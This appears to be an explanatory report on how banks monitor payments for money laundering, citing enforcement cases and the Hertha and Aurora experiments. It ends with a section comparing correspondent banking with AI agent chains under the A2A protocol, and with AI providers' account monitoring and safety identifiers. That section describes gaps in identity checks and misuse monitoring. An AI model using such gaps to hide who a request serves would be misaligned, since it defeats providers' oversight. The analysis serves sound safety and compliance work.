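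Some reports can be worth far more than others, which is one reason to tolerate false alarms. In 2025 the German FIU temporarily blocked suspicious transactions in 106 cases, worth about €752 million in total, and a single case accounted for €585 million. A system that found that case might be worth running even if it also produced thousands of useless alerts. However, more than half of the 106 cases began with information from foreign authorities.

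The reply works only if reviewers can tell a correct alert from a false one. A doctor's second test is more accurate than the first, but a correspondent bank's second test is often a closer reading of the same payment message, followed by a question to the respondent bank. If the respondent is dishonest, the correspondent has spent $50 and still doesn't know whether the alert is correct, and the cost of $1,300 per correct alert no longer means much. The correspondent also needs enough staff to reach the correct alerts in time, and it has to act on what they find.

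The precision a bank needs also depends on what it does with an alert. Suppose refusing an illicit payment prevents $5,000 of harm on average, and refusing a legitimate one causes $500 of harm. Refusing then does more good than harm only if the chance of crime is above about 9% (500 / 5,500). An alert with a 3.85% chance of being correct justifies a review but not a refusal. Closing a respondent's account requires much stronger evidence, because it can cut off thousands of honest customers.

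A correspondent can get some of that evidence by looking at a respondent's alerts together. The rules in the example would flag about 2.1% of an ordinary respondent's payments. If 20% of a respondent's payments were illicit, the same rules would flag 17.6% of all its payments, and 91% of those alerts would be correct. The New York bank could not learn this from any one alert, but it would notice that one respondent's alert rate was eight times as high as the others'. It would still have to rule out an innocent explanation, such as the respondent having many money-transfer companies among its customers. That is easier than clearing thousands of payments one at a time, because the bank can visit the respondent and examine its controls.

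## Payments that never raise an alert

A bank reviews only the payments that raise an alert. It can therefore count its false alarms, but it usually doesn't learn that it missed an illicit payment until the police, a regulator or a journalist finds it, often years later.

### Why banks don't know their detection rate

In the earlier example of one million payments, the bank knows that its system raised 20,780 alerts and, if its reviewers are good, that 800 of them were correct. It does not know that 200 of the 979,220 payments that raised no alert were illicit, so it cannot work out that its detection rate is 80%. If the system had missed 2,000 illicit payments instead, the rate would be 29%, but the bank would see the same alerts, file the same reports and need the same number of staff.

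Confirmed crimes could provide some of the missing information, but they are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of the crime that occurs. The Wolfsberg Group cites a 2016 estimate by Europol, the EU's police agency, that EU authorities confiscated only 1.1% of criminal profits. It also cites a FATF finding that money laundering convictions often do not match the main risks in each country.

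Some illicit payments raise no alert because the bank has left them out of its monitoring, and others because a rule does not work as intended. A bank can fix both problems itself, but it can do little alone about payments that look like legitimate business in the information it has.

### The countries HSBC left out

HSBC Bank USA, the American arm of the British bank HSBC, processed more than 100 million wire transfers (electronic payments between banks) from 2006 to 2009, worth over $300 trillion. It rated countries as standard, medium, cautionary or high risk, and set its monitoring system to skip customers in the first two categories, including foreign banks with correspondent accounts, unless it had classified the customer as high-risk for another reason. More than $200 trillion in transfers passed without automated review, according to the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*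 (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate when it settled with prosecutors.

HSBC Bank USA kept Mexico in the standard category, the lowest of the four, until May 2009, although the State Department had called Mexico a primary concern for money laundering as early as 2000. From 2006 until then, the system skipped more than 316,000 transactions from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion.

HSBC Mexico was both a respondent and a sister company of HSBC Bank USA. HSBC Bank USA's written policy was not to carry out due diligence on other members of the group, though American law makes no exception for them. The parent company knew that HSBC Mexico's controls were weak but did not warn the American bank. When an American executive later asked why, the group's head of compliance replied that HSBC does not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another". HSBC Bank USA had therefore neither assessed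 HSBC Mexico nor monitored its transfers, the two checks FATF relies on when it excuses correspondents from identifying underlying customers.

Monitoring Mexican transfers would have required more staff. In March 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month, which left them less than three minutes for each. If the excluded transfers had raised alerts at the same rate, the number of alerts would have roughly tripled. By the time of the settlement, HSBC Bank USA had about 430 people reviewing wire alerts.

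A bank that rates Mexico as low risk, and so does not monitor payments from there, will find few suspicious ones. The lack of alerts can then seem to confirm the rating. This is why it is important that the Wolfsberg Group, which encourages banks to drop unproductive monitoring, also advises them to keep testing whatever they have dropped.

Banks have made similar exclusions since. TD Bank intentionally left most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, an American bank payment system, out of its automated monitoring. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024, according to the US Department of Justice. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023.

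### Standard Chartered's rulebook

HSBC's system worked as the bank had set it up, but the monitoring system at the New York branch of Standard Chartered, another British bank, did not work as the bank's own documents described.

The branch processes dollar payments for the group's businesses in other countries. After a 2012 settlement, the state regulator installed an independent monitor there to report back on the branch's controls. The monitor gathered past payment data and tried to test the branch's detection rules by following the rulebook that set them out.

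The rulebook did not match most of the rules the system was running, and those rules contained errors or were incomplete. As a result, the system failed to flag a significant number of potentially high-risk payments, according to the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS, 2014). Many of these payments came from the group's Hong Kong subsidiary and its branches in the United Arab Emirates.

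Standard Chartered paid a $300 million penalty. The New York branch also had to stop processing dollar payments for the Hong Kong subsidiary's high-risk retail business clients until its rules met a standard the monitor approved. For payments of $3,000 or more, it had to obtain the payer's name and address from other parts of the group, and check more closely any payment that did not give the payee's country.

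NYDFS did not publish how many payments the system missed or how many of those were illicit. Hong Kong may have featured so heavily partly because it was the group's top source of commercial dollar payments through New York, according to the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *US action against Standard Chartered Bank* (2014). The HKMA added that it had no significant concerns about the subsidiary's own controls, though as the subsidiary's supervisor it had some stake in that judgement.

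Standard Chartered accepted responsibility. American Banker reported that before the settlement, the bank had argued that the lapse was a technical failure, not a deliberate attempt to hide payments. That may well be true, but the same payments get through whether a gap is accidental or deliberate.

### What testing would have shown

The regulator's order does not describe the individual errors, but an invented example shows how one can go unnoticed. Suppose a programmer sets up the earlier rule for new payers, with its limit of $1 million in 30 days, but totals the payments by calendar month. A payer who sends $600,000 on 28 March and $600,000 on 2 April should raise an alert but doesn't. The rule still flags other payers, so staff have no obvious reason to suspect it.

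Before launch, a tester could enter those two payments and see whether the alert appears. A second programmer could also rebuild the rule from the rulebook and compare the alerts, as HKMA did in its review. For either test, the bank only has to know what its rule is supposed to flag, not which payments were criminal.

Testing after launch can find problems that appear once live data reaches the system. The most basic check compares the number and value of payments in the bank's main records with those that reached the monitoring system. Metro Bank, a British retail bank, had an error in the code that fed data to its monitoring system. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024), the bank found the error only after almost three years, in April 2019, while testing an upgrade to its main records system.

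These tests will not reveal that a rule is missing. The FCA also fined HSBC's British bank £63.9 million for weaknesses in its monitoring between 2010 and 2018. One weakness was that the bank did not consider whether its rules covered the relevant risks until 2014, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA fines HSBC £63.9 million for deficient transaction monitoring controls*. Even if every rule had worked, the bank would not have known which kinds of laundering it had no rule for.

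### New York's Part 504

In June 2016 the New York regulator issued a rule on monitoring programmes called Part 504. It obliges senior managers or the board to certify each year that the bank complies, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The text, which Justia publishes, requires a bank to do the following, as far as each applies:

- base its monitoring on an assessment of its own risks, and match the rules to its products, customers and counterparties
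- test the whole system before and after launch, including the incoming data, the logic of the rules and the resulting alerts
- document the current rules, with their thresholds and the assumptions behind them
- identify every source of relevant data, and check that the data reaches the system complete and accurate
- keep analysing whether the rules and thresholds are still relevant
- control and record any changes to the programme
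- document any part that needs major repair, along with the planned work, and let the regulator inspect the record

A bank that did all this would probably have found errors like Standard Chartered's, because it would have had to compare its written rules with the ones its system was running. Part 504 might have done less about HSBC's exclusion, because HSBC's monitoring followed a risk assessment that was wrong about Mexico.

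Part 504 also requires only that the programme be "reasonably designed". According to the law firm WilmerHale (2016), the regulator adopted a reasonableness standard for the rule's section on sanctions filters after industry comments. Given the public warnings, a regulator could still have argued that giving Mexico the lowest rating was unreasonable, but it would have had to challenge the bank's judgement as well as its software.

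### Drug money that pays for real goods

Even if HSBC had monitored Mexico with perfectly written rules, it might have missed much of the drug money. At least $881 million in drug proceeds passed through HSBC Bank USA, and a significant part of it moved through a scheme called the black market peso exchange. The US Department of Justice describes how it worked:

1. Traffickers sold drugs in the United States, smuggled the cash to Mexico and deposited it at HSBC Mexico.
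2. A middleman, called a peso broker, bought the dollars from the cartel at a discount. He paid with Colombian pesos that belonged to businesses in Colombia.
3. The broker wired the dollars from HSBC Mexico to exporters in the United States, to pay for goods those businesses wanted.
4. The exporters shipped the goods to Colombia, where the businesses sold them for pesos.

The cartel ended up with pesos in Colombia without sending any money there. HSBC Bank USA processed many of the wires in the third step, and each would have looked like an account holder in Mexico paying an American exporter. The exporter and the goods were real. The payment messages would not have shown the most suspicious part of the scheme, which happened at the branches of HSBC Mexico, where traffickers deposited hundreds of thousands of dollars a day in boxes built to fit the teller windows.

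Better rules cannot separate payments that look the same. Suppose a correspondent bank processes 50,000 payments a month to American exporters, and 100 of them come from peso brokers but match the rest in amount, country and wording. A rule based on those fields will flag about the same share of both groups. To catch 80 of the 100, it would have to flag about 40,000 payments. Only one alert in 500 would be correct, and since one in 500 of all the payments comes from a peso broker, a flagged payment would be no more suspicious than any other.

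Real launderers rarely disguise their payments this well. A broker who buys for several Colombian businesses may pay exporters in unrelated trades, and a correspondent could notice this if it worked out what each exporter sells. Shipping documents would show that goods a Mexican customer had paid for were going to Colombia. But the correspondent would need a reason to ask for them, because it cannot request documents for all 50,000 payments. The Wolfsberg Group points out that launderers can also read the published lists of warning signs and adjust their payments to avoid them.

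Customers can also spread their payments across several correspondents, each of which sees only its own share. If the Lima bank has dollar accounts at three New York banks, a new company that banks in Lima could send $900,000 through each of them in a month. The total is $2.7 million, but each correspondent would see less than the $1 million that triggers the rule for new payers. Each could lower its threshold to $800,000 and accept more false alarms, but the company could then send some of the money through a fourth bank. The correspondents would have to pool their data to see the full amount.

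HSBC Bank USA also bought surplus dollar banknotes from HSBC Mexico, more than $9.4 billion of them between July 2006 and December 2008, which gave it another way to notice that something was wrong there. In November 2007, Mexico's central bank asked HSBC Mexico why it was exporting far more dollars than its market share would suggest. HSBC Bank USA could have asked the same question, but it had stopped its regular monthly monitoring of banknote purchases from affiliates in July 2006. As with Danske Bank's Estonian branch, the respondent bank was easier to recognise as a problem than any single payment.

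### How a bank can estimate what it misses

The quickest method is to have people who did not write the rules invent test payments that should raise alerts, and run them alongside real ones through a copy of the system. One invented transfer from HSBC Mexico would have exposed the exclusion, and a few dozen test payments might have exposed some of Standard Chartered's errors.

If 190 out of 200 invented payments raise alerts, the system detects 95% of the cases the testers thought of. Its detection rate for real crime could be much lower, because launderers use methods the testers have not imagined. The test also leaves out human review unless the bank gives reviewers some of the invented cases without telling them. At HSBC in 2008, a reviewer might have spent less than three minutes on an alert raised by an invented payment.

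In a more ambitious version, the Wolfsberg Group wants banks to study large past laundering operations and use them to design "stress tests" for similar anomalies across the bank. One example is a network of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A bank that monitors customers one at a time can miss such a network because each mule may do nothing remarkable. But these tests are still based on schemes that somebody has already uncovered.

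Banks can also test their monitoring on real cases by checking how many customers who were later convicted had made payments that raised alerts at the time. This can overstate the detection rate, because the bank's own alerts may have led to some of the convictions. Suppose a bank finds 100 convicted customers, of whom its system had flagged 68, and 60 of the investigations began with the bank's own reports. The system had necessarily flagged those 60. Of the other 40, whom the police found by themselves, it had flagged only 8, which is a detection rate of 20%, compared with 68% for the whole group.

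The 20% is a fairer estimate, but it applies only to criminals whom the police can catch without the bank's help. It also reflects the rules of several years ago, because trials take time. A correspondent also has trouble matching court records, which name people, to its payment messages, which name their shell companies. The Wolfsberg Group suggests a faster variant, which is to examine suspicious activity reports that began with a staff referral and ask why the system had not raised an alert. This produces more cases, but they are suspicions rather than proven crimes.

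Only sampling covers payments that nobody has any reason to suspect. A bank draws unflagged payments at random, investigates them as if they had raised alerts and scales up the result. In the example, 200 of the 979,220 unflagged payments were illicit, or about one in 4,900. A sample of 1,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no illicit payments. If it did contain none, the bank could say with 95% confidence only that it had missed fewer than about 2,900, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 21% to 100%. To find ten illicit payments, it would have to review about 49,000 unflagged ones. At half an hour each, that would take more than twice as long as reviewing all its alerts.

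Banks therefore tend to sample where they expect to find something, just below their thresholds. If the example bank had 20,000 payments in that band, sampled 1,000 and found five illicit ones, it could estimate that it had missed about 100 there, but it would have learned nothing about the other 959,220 payments. The Wolfsberg Group similarly criticizes banks that test for missed cases by lowering a threshold by, say, 10%. It recommends testing entirely new models on unflagged activity instead.

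As in the threshold tests, reviewers can clear illicit payments by mistake. They would probably clear a peso broker's payment to a real exporter, so the estimate is least reliable for the best-disguised payments.

Sampling can still give strong evidence that a bank is missing suspicious activity. U.S. Bank, based in Cincinnati, limited the number of alerts its system raised each month, and from 2007 it had investigators review samples of transactions from just below the limits. (U.S. Bank is its real name, unlike the prosecutors' labels in the Danske case.) In November 2011 its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The 19 American banks in the 2017 survey filed reports on roughly one in 25 alerts, or 4%, so the activity just below U.S.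 Bank's limits looked far more suspicious than a typical alert elsewhere.

Some employees wanted to review more alerts, but the limits let U.S. Bank manage with about 30 investigators, so it kept the limits and stopped the sampling in April 2012. It later reviewed a limited period, mostly six-month stretches in 2013 and 2014, and filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity it had missed because the alerts were suppressed.

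## Whether machine learning and shared data improve detection

A bank that has fixed its rules and hired enough reviewers will still miss criminal payments that look like ordinary business. Banks hope to catch more of them by using machine learning and by combining data from several banks. Most of the published evidence comes from experiments on artificial payments, where researchers planted the crimes themselves. This let them count how many crimes the models missed, which a bank cannot do with real payments.

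### Learning from past cases, and looking for outliers

A supervised model learns from examples that people have labelled. The bank describes thousands of past accounts by figures such as the number of payees and the share of income sent out within three days. It labels each account according to whether it led to a suspicious activity report. Training software adjusts the model until its scores separate the reported accounts from the others as well as possible. The trained model can combine many weak signs, such as round sums, a shared address and a new account.

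The labels record what the bank reported, not what was criminal, so every launderer the old system missed goes into the training data as an example of a legitimate customer. HSBC Bank USA's system skipped transfers from HSBC Mexico for years, so a model trained on the bank's reports from that time would have had very few reports about Mexico to learn from. It might even have learned to treat a Mexican payer as a sign that a payment was legitimate.

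Testing the model on past reports would not reveal the problem. Suppose a bank's records contain 1,000 illicit payments, of which it reported 800 and missed 200 that follow a different pattern. A new model finds 95% of the 800 and none of the 200. The bank would measure a detection rate of 95%, but the true rate would be 76%.

An unsupervised model needs no labels because it looks for outliers. One common type, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the accounts at random points, for instance into those with more than 40 payees and those with fewer. An account that ends up alone after a few splits is unusual. The model does not inherit the old system's mistakes, but it has no information about crime. It would probably flag the Lima shoe retailer for its sudden payments to Vietnam and miss a peso broker whose payments resemble everyone else's.

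### Using the links between accounts

Either kind of model can include figures about an account's connections, such as how many of its payers also pay one another. A graph neural network goes further. It starts with a list of numbers describing each account, then updates each list in rounds, using the lists of the accounts that sent it money or received money from it. After one round, an account's numbers reflect its direct counterparties, and after two, its counterparties' counterparties as well. An ordinary-looking company could therefore get a high score because all its payers received their money from the same new account.

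The model can only use links that appear in its data, and no single bank sees all of a chain that runs through several banks. This is the main argument for monitoring across banks, and two projects have tested it.

### Project Hertha: monitoring without knowing the customers

*Project Hertha*, published in June 2025, describes an experiment in which the BIS Innovation Hub (the BIS's technology research arm) and the Bank of England tested how much money laundering the operator of a payment system could detect from very little data. The operator saw the time, amount and purpose of each payment, and a code in place of each party's identity. It did not know the customers, so its position was close to a correspondent bank's.

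The data was synthetic. The researchers trained an AI model on anonymised bank records and used it to simulate a year of British retail payments, 308 million in total, across 1.8 million accounts. They divided the accounts among eight artificial banks, then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice, so that 1% of accounts were illicit.

The training data covered nine months and included seven of the ten types of scheme. The researchers compared banks working alone, the operator working alone, and banks that fed the operator's risk scores into their own models. All three used the same kind of supervised model and flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

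| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Operator alone | Banks with the operator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Surprisingly, the operator found almost as many illicit accounts as banks that had full records of their own customers. Adding its scores to the banks' models helped less than one might expect. The BIS Innovation Hub reports that the banks found 12% more illicit accounts, which raised the illicit share of flagged accounts by five percentage points. If the banks flagged 1,000 accounts, about 490 would be illicit instead of 440, and the rest would be false alarms.

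With a base rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, only about 9% of the accounts that equally accurate models flagged would be illicit.

The improvement also varied widely around the average. The operator's scores helped most with schemes that moved money through many accounts at different banks, doubling the accuracy of detection for some of them. They helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, as the one at HSBC Mexico did.

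Labels made a far bigger difference than the operator's scores. Using the operator's data, the supervised model found 39% of illicit accounts and the unsupervised model found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the unsupervised model's alerts were false. Outlier detection should be most useful on new types of scheme, but the unsupervised model found only 5% of those accounts, against 31% for the supervised model. However, the new schemes shared several features with the old ones, such as large cash deposits and money moving rapidly through new accounts, so a supervised model might do worse against a method that nobody had anticipated.

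More advanced models also improved detection, as measured by average precision, which summarises a model's precision across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. A deep-learning model raised the operator's score from 0.40 to 0.46, and from 0.10 to 0.23 on new schemes.

A correspondent would probably get weaker results than the operator did. The simulation covered one country and left out company accounts, whereas correspondents mostly handle cross-border payments, many of them between companies. The operator also saw every payment in its system, while a correspondent sees only those a respondent chooses to send through it. The design also relies on honest banks, because the operator reports its suspicions to the bank that holds the account. Danske Bank's Estonian branch could have used such reports to warn its customers.

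### Project Aurora: monitoring across banks and borders

An earlier experiment, the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), found much larger gains. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies that used 29 financial institutions in six countries, including two kinds of laundering. In one, money spread out through layers of accounts and then came back together. In the other, launderers split cash into deposits below the reporting threshold before moving it on.

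The researchers ran a set of rules and four machine-learning models on three views of the same data: each institution's own payments, all payments in one country, and all payments in the six countries. With only a single institution's payments, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine-learning models found more than twice as many. A graph neural network with payments from all six countries found about 80%.

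Most of the supervised models also produced about 40% fewer false alarms than rules applied within single institutions when the models were likewise limited to one institution's data, and about 75% fewer when they used national data.

Part of the difference from Hertha comes from the schemes tested. The BIS Innovation Hub chose complex techniques that spread money across institutions and borders, which it considered "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project". Hertha included some schemes with little or no network to find. Hertha's banks also started from a stronger position because they already had trained models and full customer records.

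Aurora's data was also cleaner than any correspondent bank's. Every institution filled in all the same fields, no laundering operation lasted more than 14 days, and launderers did not change their methods in response to the models. Both projects also gave their supervised models perfectly accurate labels, which no real bank has. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which approach works best than of how much crime a bank would catch.

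A second phase of Aurora began in 2025 and is meant to include real-world trials. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* page describes a call for case studies and a workshop in Stockholm that October, but reports no new measurements.

### The industry's case against fixed rules

The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (August 2025) argues that banks' rule-based systems are near the limit of what they can do. Broad rules produce weak reports, and a supervised model trained on those reports learns to produce more of them. The group therefore wants banks to grade their past reports, separating the well-founded ones from those they filed defensively.

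It recommends combining rules, supervised models and unsupervised models, using the unsupervised models to detect unknown risks. Hertha's results are a reason to expect little from the unsupervised models.

The group also accepts that a new system may miss activity the old one would have reported, as long as it gives the police better leads overall. It objects to banks testing these models as strictly as their financial risk models. Overlapping reviews can delay a new model by months, and an imperfect model may still find crime that the bank would otherwise miss.

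That is a reasonable argument, but the group's members would save money if reviews were lighter, and Standard Chartered's faulty rules went unnoticed for lack of testing. The group's measure of detection also counts only known suspicious activity, so it might not show that a new model had stopped finding a whole category of crime.

One clear advantage of rules is that a reviewer knows why an alert appeared. A model's score may reflect dozens of factors, so the Wolfsberg Group suggests using large language models to summarise the main ones for reviewers. A bank would need to check these summaries against the scores, because a plausible summary can be wrong.

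### Trials by banks and Swift

Swift led a test of shared fraud detection with 13 international banks. They used federated learning, in which each bank trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares what the model has learned, but not the data. Swift (2025) reported in its own publication that the shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on a single bank's data. The test used ten million artificial payments, and Swift planned to use real ones in a second phase.

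Singapore has gone further with real data. In May 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), announced a trial with five banks, the police and the government's technology agency. Payments Industry Intelligence's *MAS puts AI at the centre of scam prevention* reports that the trial uses historical payments and real account numbers to test whether a pooled model beats the banks' own systems. PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that by November the banks had begun pooling data and MAS was planning a 2027 study for a shared detection system.

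Scams are easier to learn to detect than laundering because victims report them, which gives banks fairly reliable labels. Success against scams may not carry over to laundering. Singapore's COSMIC platform, which six large banks have used since April 2024 to share information about risky customers, is closer to what a correspondent bank needs. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that the regulator, MAS, assessing its own platform, credits it with helping banks to identify suspicious networks, file more reports and close a significant number of questionable accounts.

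### What banks may share

Banks cannot freely pool data on their customers' payments. They owe customers confidentiality, data protection laws restrict what they may do with personal information, and some countries require data to stay within their borders. Banks must also avoid tipping off a customer under suspicion, which becomes harder as more people learn of the suspicion. A mistaken suspicion does more damage once several banks share it, because the customer may lose all their accounts at once.

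The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, lets banks form partnerships to exchange information about customers, but they must first notify their supervisors and assess the effect on data protection. They may share information only about customers who present a higher risk or whose risk they cannot judge without more information. A bank must also make its own assessment before acting on another bank's information. These terms would suit a platform like COSMIC better than a system like Aurora's, which needs data on everyone's payments, including those of people who are not under suspicion.

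Technology can reduce the conflict. Singapore's trial hashes identifiers such as account numbers, replacing them with codes so that banks can match accounts without exchanging the numbers. MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026) also mentions strict controls on access.

Aurora's researchers first tried to encrypt all the data in a form that software can analyse without decrypting it, but the encrypted files were too large to handle. They then encrypted only the personal details and added random noise to the payment data. In the simulation, this protection only slightly reduced the share of launderers that a central cross-border system found, from about 80% to about 75%. It does not by itself give a bank the legal right to share the data.

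### A better model or a wider view

In Aurora, machine learning and shared data contributed about equally. Better models roughly doubled detection inside single institutions, from 25% to over 50%, and the cross-border view accounted for most of the remaining rise to 80%. Hertha suggests that the model and its labels matter more, since the wider view added only five points once banks had a good supervised model.

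Aurora's results also suggest that banks can gain a lot by sharing what they have learned about laundering without sharing their customers' payments. With privacy protection, a system that pooled all the payments in each country found about 60% of launderers. Federated learning across borders, in which institutions shared no payments, found slightly under 70%. However, it was worse at revealing how the launderers were connected, which investigators need to know.

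On this evidence, a bank that still relies on crude rules would probably gain most from a supervised model, if its labels are good. Seeing payments across many banks matters most against schemes that spread across them. A large correspondent bank already sees some of these payments, but its labels are poor because it seldom learns who an underlying customer was or whether its suspicion was correct. It might therefore gain more from learning how investigations by other banks and the police ended than from seeing more payments.

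## How AI services screen tasks when they cannot see who asked

A correspondent bank receives at least a name for the customer behind each payment, but when one company's AI agent hands a task to another company's agent, the second company may not receive a name for whoever requested it.

### A task that passes through three companies

Suppose the owner of a bakery in Porto asks an AI assistant to find a cheaper flour supplier. The assistant lists ten mills and asks a procurement company's agent to compare them. The procurement agent compares the prices itself but asks a research company's agent, which can search business registers and the web, to check the mills' finances.

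The bakery owner is the upstream principal, the person all this work is for. The research company, which runs the receiving agent, is in the position of the correspondent bank. The procurement agent is an intermediary agent in the position of the respondent bank, and the assistant is a second intermediary further back, like a nested bank.

The agents might communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation two months later. It lets an agent delegate work to another company's agent without seeing that agent's tools, memory or plans. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), dates version 1.0 to March 2026. Current products still use that version. For example, MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list protocol version 1.0.0 for a release of 2 November 2026.

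More than 150 organisations supported the standard by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). However, in *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*, an engineer who writes as kt found few detailed public examples of companies using it, and noted that most systems with several agents run them all inside one program. Chains like the bakery owner's are possible today but may not yet be common.

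### What the research agent receives

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields in version 1 of the protocol. None of them is for the upstream principal.

The procurement agent's message contains the request, as text, files or structured data. It also has a required field for the sender's role, but this only shows whether the sender is the calling side or the answering side. The role here is therefore "user", although no human wrote the message. The procurement agent could add the bakery owner's name in a free-form space for extra information, but the research agent would have no way to check it.

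When the research agent accepts the work, its server creates a task, which is a record with a number, a status, a history of messages and any results. A separate context number can link several tasks from one conversation. The research company can use it to see that ten requests belong together, but not whose they are.

The procurement agent proves its own identity with credentials, such as an API key (a secret string that identifies a customer's software), an access token or a digital certificate. It usually sends these in the headers of the web request, outside the message. According to the A2A project's 2025 guide for businesses, the messages carry no user or client identity, and the credentials may represent an end user, a piece of software or both. If the bakery owner had her own account with the research company, an agent could in principle present a token in her name. In the example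 she has never heard of the company, so the credentials identify only the procurement agent.

This design makes sense because, as kt points out, anyone can write any name in a message, whereas the receiving company can verify a signed token in a header with standard software. But the company checks only the direct caller. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) analysed version 1.0.0 of the protocol and found that each pair of neighbouring agents establishes identity afresh and nothing passes it along the chain. They reported this to the protocol's maintainers and are working with them on changes to the specification.

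The last element is the agent card, a public description of an agent that includes its name, provider, skills and the credentials it accepts. Callers read the card before sending work, so the procurement agent reads the research agent's card but does not send one back. The research agent could look for the procurement agent's card if the procurement company publishes it. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, objects that the identities on these cards are self-declared. A company can sign its card, but Ghumare explains that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card. The reader still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

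Trace numbers sent outside the message offer a further clue. Engineers use them to follow one request through several systems, and the 2025 guide recommends that agents pass them on. If all three companies kept these numbers and compared their records, they could trace the research task back to the bakery owner's assistant, but the research company could not do this alone.

| Correspondent banking | Agents using A2A | What it reveals about the upstream principal |
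|---|---|---|
| Underlying customer | Upstream principal (the bakery owner) | – |
| Respondent bank | Intermediary agent that calls directly (the procurement agent) | Nothing, unless it volunteers information |
| Nested bank | Earlier intermediary agent (the assistant) | Nothing, and the research agent may not know it exists |
| Correspondent bank | Receiving agent (the research agent) | – |
| Payer's name and account number | No standard field | Nothing |
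| Amount, payee and stated purpose | Text, files and data in the message | Only what they happen to mention |
| Respondent's account with the correspondent | Caller's credentials | Usually nothing, because they identify the caller |
| Respondent's description of its own business | Intermediary's agent card, if it has one | Nothing |
| Request for information | Pausing the task to ask for input or authorisation | Whatever the intermediary answers |
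| Refusing a payment | Rejecting the task | Nothing |

Unlike a payment message, which names the parties but barely explains the payment, an A2A message may describe the work in great detail without naming anyone. Even so, *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open-source project that develops identity tools for agents, notes that a task contains no declared intent, meaning a formal statement of what the work is for. The research agent receives a request for the finances of ten mills but has to infer the reason for it.

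The protocol does let the research agent ask, by marking the task as needing input or authorisation and explaining what is missing. Ghumare describes how a caller working for another agent can pause its own task and pass an authorisation request further back. The procurement agent could do this until the question reached the bakery owner, or it could answer the question itself, and the research agent might not be able to tell who had answered.

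### Monitoring by account

Companies that sell access to AI models already face this problem without A2A. Many of their customers are platforms that build a product on the model and send it requests from their own users. The provider has a contract with the platform and knows its account, but it doesn't know the people typing the requests.

The basic safeguard is to monitor each account. OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks* describes software that classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* also lists excessive or abnormal usage and the unauthorised sharing of API keys among the reasons for a warning.

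OpenAI also monitors accounts for suspicious cybersecurity activity on its models with the strongest hacking abilities, and may suspend access while it reviews what it found. *Cybersecurity checks* says this will sometimes affect legitimate security researchers, though OpenAI expects it to affect only a small portion of traffic. The document gives no figures for alerts or false alarms, so outsiders cannot compare the precision of OpenAI's monitoring with a bank's.

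Suspending a whole platform because of one user is like closing a respondent bank's account because of one of its customers. It stops the misuse but also cuts off the platform's other users.

### Marking a user without naming them

OpenAI avoids this with the safety identifier, a string of characters that platforms attach to each request to show which of their users it came from. The string stays the same for each user but need not reveal who they are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells platforms to hash the username or email address, as the banks in Singapore's trial do with account numbers. Platforms can send a session number for visitors who have not logged in. The identifier replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

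An invented example shows how much it can help to group requests by user identifier. Suppose a platform sends 200,000 requests a day from 10,000 users, and the provider's software wrongly raises alerts on 1% of ordinary requests. The provider then expects about 2,000 alerts a day from the platform's account, with a standard deviation of about 45 if they occur independently. One day a single user sends 100 requests, and 60 of them raise alerts. The account's total rises to about 2,060, which is within its normal variation. But if the provider groups the requests by identifier, it sees 60 alerts from a user who would be expected to raise about one.

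The identifier also makes a narrower response possible. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity on a platform that sends identifiers, it may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. For individual users, OpenAI may also delay a response while it runs more checks, or block the identifier completely when it is highly confident of a violation. It cannot currently unblock an identifier, even if it blocked the user by mistake.

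Safety identifiers are in use, but OpenAI only recommends them, and they depend on the platform's honesty and care. OpenAI asks platforms to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, because a new account would normally bring a new identifier. Danske Bank's Estonian branch had an equivalent duty when its correspondents turned customers away, but it moved the owners' business to other companies. OpenAI also advises platforms to make users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. A respondent bank, by contrast, is legally required to identify its customers.

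The identifier can already pass through more than one company. Vercel, which hosts software for other businesses, runs a gateway that sends its customers' requests to many AI models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the gateway forwards an identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, using the field each provider has for it. If one provider is unavailable and the request goes to another, the identifier goes with it.

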